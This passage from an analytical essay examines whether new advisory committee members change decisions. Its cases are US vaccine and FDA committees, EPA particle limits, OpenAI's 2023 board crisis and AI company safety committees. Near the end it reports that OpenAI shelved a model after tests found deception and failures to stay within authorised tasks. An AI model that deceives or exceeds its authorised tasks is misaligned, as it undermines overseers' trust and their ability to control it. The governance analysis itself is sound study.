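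Meanwhile, Kennedy gave the committee a new charter in June 2026, which shifted its focus from vaccines towards other ways of preventing disease and redefined the qualifications for membership. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* quotes a lawyer for the medical organisations, who says the charter "does not cure the problems we are challenging". The health department says the charter clarifies the committee's role and preserves its mission.

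An appointing authority can defeat staggered terms by waiting for them all to run out. Voting members of a second body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, used to serve overlapping four-year terms, but every term has run out since the committee last met in September 2024, and Kennedy can now fill all the seats at once. An AI company could prevent this by letting members stay until their successors take over, or by giving someone else the right to fill a seat left empty for three months.

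### How often the FDA follows its drug committees

A change in a committee's advice matters less if the official who receives it often decides differently. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action agreed with 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88 percent.

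For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted accordingly after one year | FDA had acted accordingly by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 drugs after a negative vote and had not approved 5 that received a positive vote. So when the FDA and its committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more willing to approve it. In three disagreements over the safety of drugs already on sale, the FDA also declined to take a step that the committee wanted. But it was stricter than its advisers about two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab, and asked the company to withdraw them.

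Much of this apparent lean towards approval comes from the passage of time. At least 12 of the 20 approvals came more than a year after the negative vote, when the company might have had better data. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. A late approval may mean that the FDA learned something new, not that it overruled the committee. However, the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at the new evidence. It held a second vote on six drugs that had received a negative one, and the committee voted in favour each time.

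The 88 percent agreement between the FDA and its committees does not show that the committees changed many decisions. The committees supported 71 percent of the new drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 78 percent. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 62 percent of the time. Actual agreement was clearly higher, but two competent groups who read the same trial results should often agree even if neither influences the other.

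Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the close agreement between the FDA and its advisers. The FDA may find its advisers persuasive, the advisers may predict what it was going to do anyway, or it may organise the meetings to get the answer it wants. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* and found this agreement to be the most consistent result in the field. They also point out that influence on an agency's decisions is hard to demonstrate. Researchers would need to know what the FDA intended to do before each meeting, and no study has had that information.

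### Who calls the meeting and writes the question

An agency can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in both 2020 and 2021, and meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 to 8. The cost of preparing for meetings and the pandemic may explain part of this. But in 2021 the FDA authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without consulting its vaccine advisers again, after they had declined to endorse the idea a few months earlier.

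Other agencies have closed committees. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 79 of the health department's 268 advisory committees had ended and another 23 were inactive, together 38 percent of the total. The choice of members no longer matters once a committee has closed, though some of these committees may have had little left to do.

The question put to a committee can also affect how much its vote influences the decision. The FDA's advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted almost unanimously that the trials had not shown it to work. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021 because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study with Daval. Forrest and colleagues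 report that a congressional inquiry called the review process "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

An official with the final say can also disagree with a committee. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, after a committee voted against it. The head of the agency's drug centre overruled its scientific reviewers, partly out of concern that a rejection might threaten the manufacturer's survival. A more sceptical committee would probably not have changed this decision, because the committee had already voted no.

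At most AI companies, management can decide which models the internal committee sees and when, and can have its own staff prepare the evidence. It can also ask the committee whether the safeguards meet the company's written standard, a narrower question than whether to release the model at all. A company that wants its committee to matter could automatically send it every model above a fixed capability threshold, let members add their own questions, and give them a budget for tests that management does not control. These changes might affect releases more than replacing one or two members would.

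### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board.

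This vote was possible because three directors had left during 2023 and the board had not replaced them. On a board of nine, the same four votes would have been one short of a majority.

The directors kept control for less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the decision, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, an economist and former Treasury secretary, joined the board.

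A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had led to Altman's removal. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. The dispute was not about a particular model, but safety may have contributed to it, because Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

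The directors' votes had legal effect but did not settle who would run OpenAI. Employees who could leave together, and an investor willing to hire them, forced a change in the board's membership. The old board made this easier by giving no specific public example of what Altman had done wrong, which left employees with little reason to take its side.

This one case does not show that a board will always lose. Staff and investors would probably object less to a two-month delay for one model than to losing a popular chief executive. A board could also explain in advance which test results would lead it to intervene. But a director who remembers 2023 may hesitate to vote for even a short delay, and D'Angelo now sits on the committee that can ask for one.

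### The model OpenAI shelved in September 2026

News came on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

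On the public record, the company made this decision itself, under its own standard. That fits OpenAI's rules, which leave releases to management. No recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group is publicly known, nor is any request or vote by the board's Safety and Security Committee, though the committee may have been involved in private. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

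Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days before the news, but the old committee could have made the same decision for any of three other reasons. GPT-6.1 was a different model from the Astra that OpenAI released before he joined, and it had failed its tests. OpenAI had also been rewriting its safety rules since August, after the Hugging Face breach, and it was about to sign the White House accord.

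Management might also have held the model back because it expected the committee to object. A committee can influence a decision this way without ever meeting about the model, and outsiders would see only a decision by management. OpenAI could clarify this by stating, for each major decision to release or withhold a model, whether the committee reviewed it and whether it asked for changes. Such statements would not reveal how to misuse a model.

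### Would the appointing authority have got its way anyway?

In both US advisory cases, officials may have chosen members who already agreed with them. If so, the new members were a result of the policy, and the final decision would have been the same without them. The order of events partly supports this objection. Kennedy restricted the COVID-19 recommendation 13 days before he dismissed the committee, and a week before naming new advisers, Regan's EPA announced that it would reconsider the particle limit.

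In an earlier decision on particles, in 2006, the committee recommended cutting the annual limit from 15 micrograms to 13 or 14, but the head of the EPA kept it at 15. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to explain any important departure from the committee's advice, and in 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the EPA because the agency had not adequately justified it. Three years later the agency adopted the limit of 12.

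A sympathetic committee can therefore make a decision easier to defend, even if the official would have tried to make it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official's preferred policy survives 60 percent of the time when the committee opposes it and 90 percent when the committee supports it. The official would probably have succeeded without changing the members, but changing them still adds 30 percentage points to the policy's chance of surviving. Murphy's ruling also supports this, since the January vaccine schedule was vulnerable in court partly because the committee had not been involved. Replacing the members carelessly created a separate legal risk.

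These cases are fairly strong evidence that new members change what a committee recommends. The members' effect on the final decision is less certain, and seems larger where the law gives the committee's advice some weight. Nothing comparable requires OpenAI's chief executive to explain, in public or in court, why they departed from the Safety Advisory Group's advice. New members of that group may therefore change its recommendations without changing many releases.

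An AI company's appointments can also follow a change in its policy. OpenAI's foundation linked Christiano's arrival to its earlier commitments to the attorneys general. The appointment may indicate that OpenAI had already become more cautious, and may also help make it more cautious. Stricter decisions afterwards would fit both explanations.

A company could learn more about whether committee members affect release decisions by having management write down its intended decision before each meeting and storing the note where nobody can alter it. If the committee then changed 3 of 20 intended releases, its members would have had some effect. The comparison would still miss any model that management held back because it expected the members to object.
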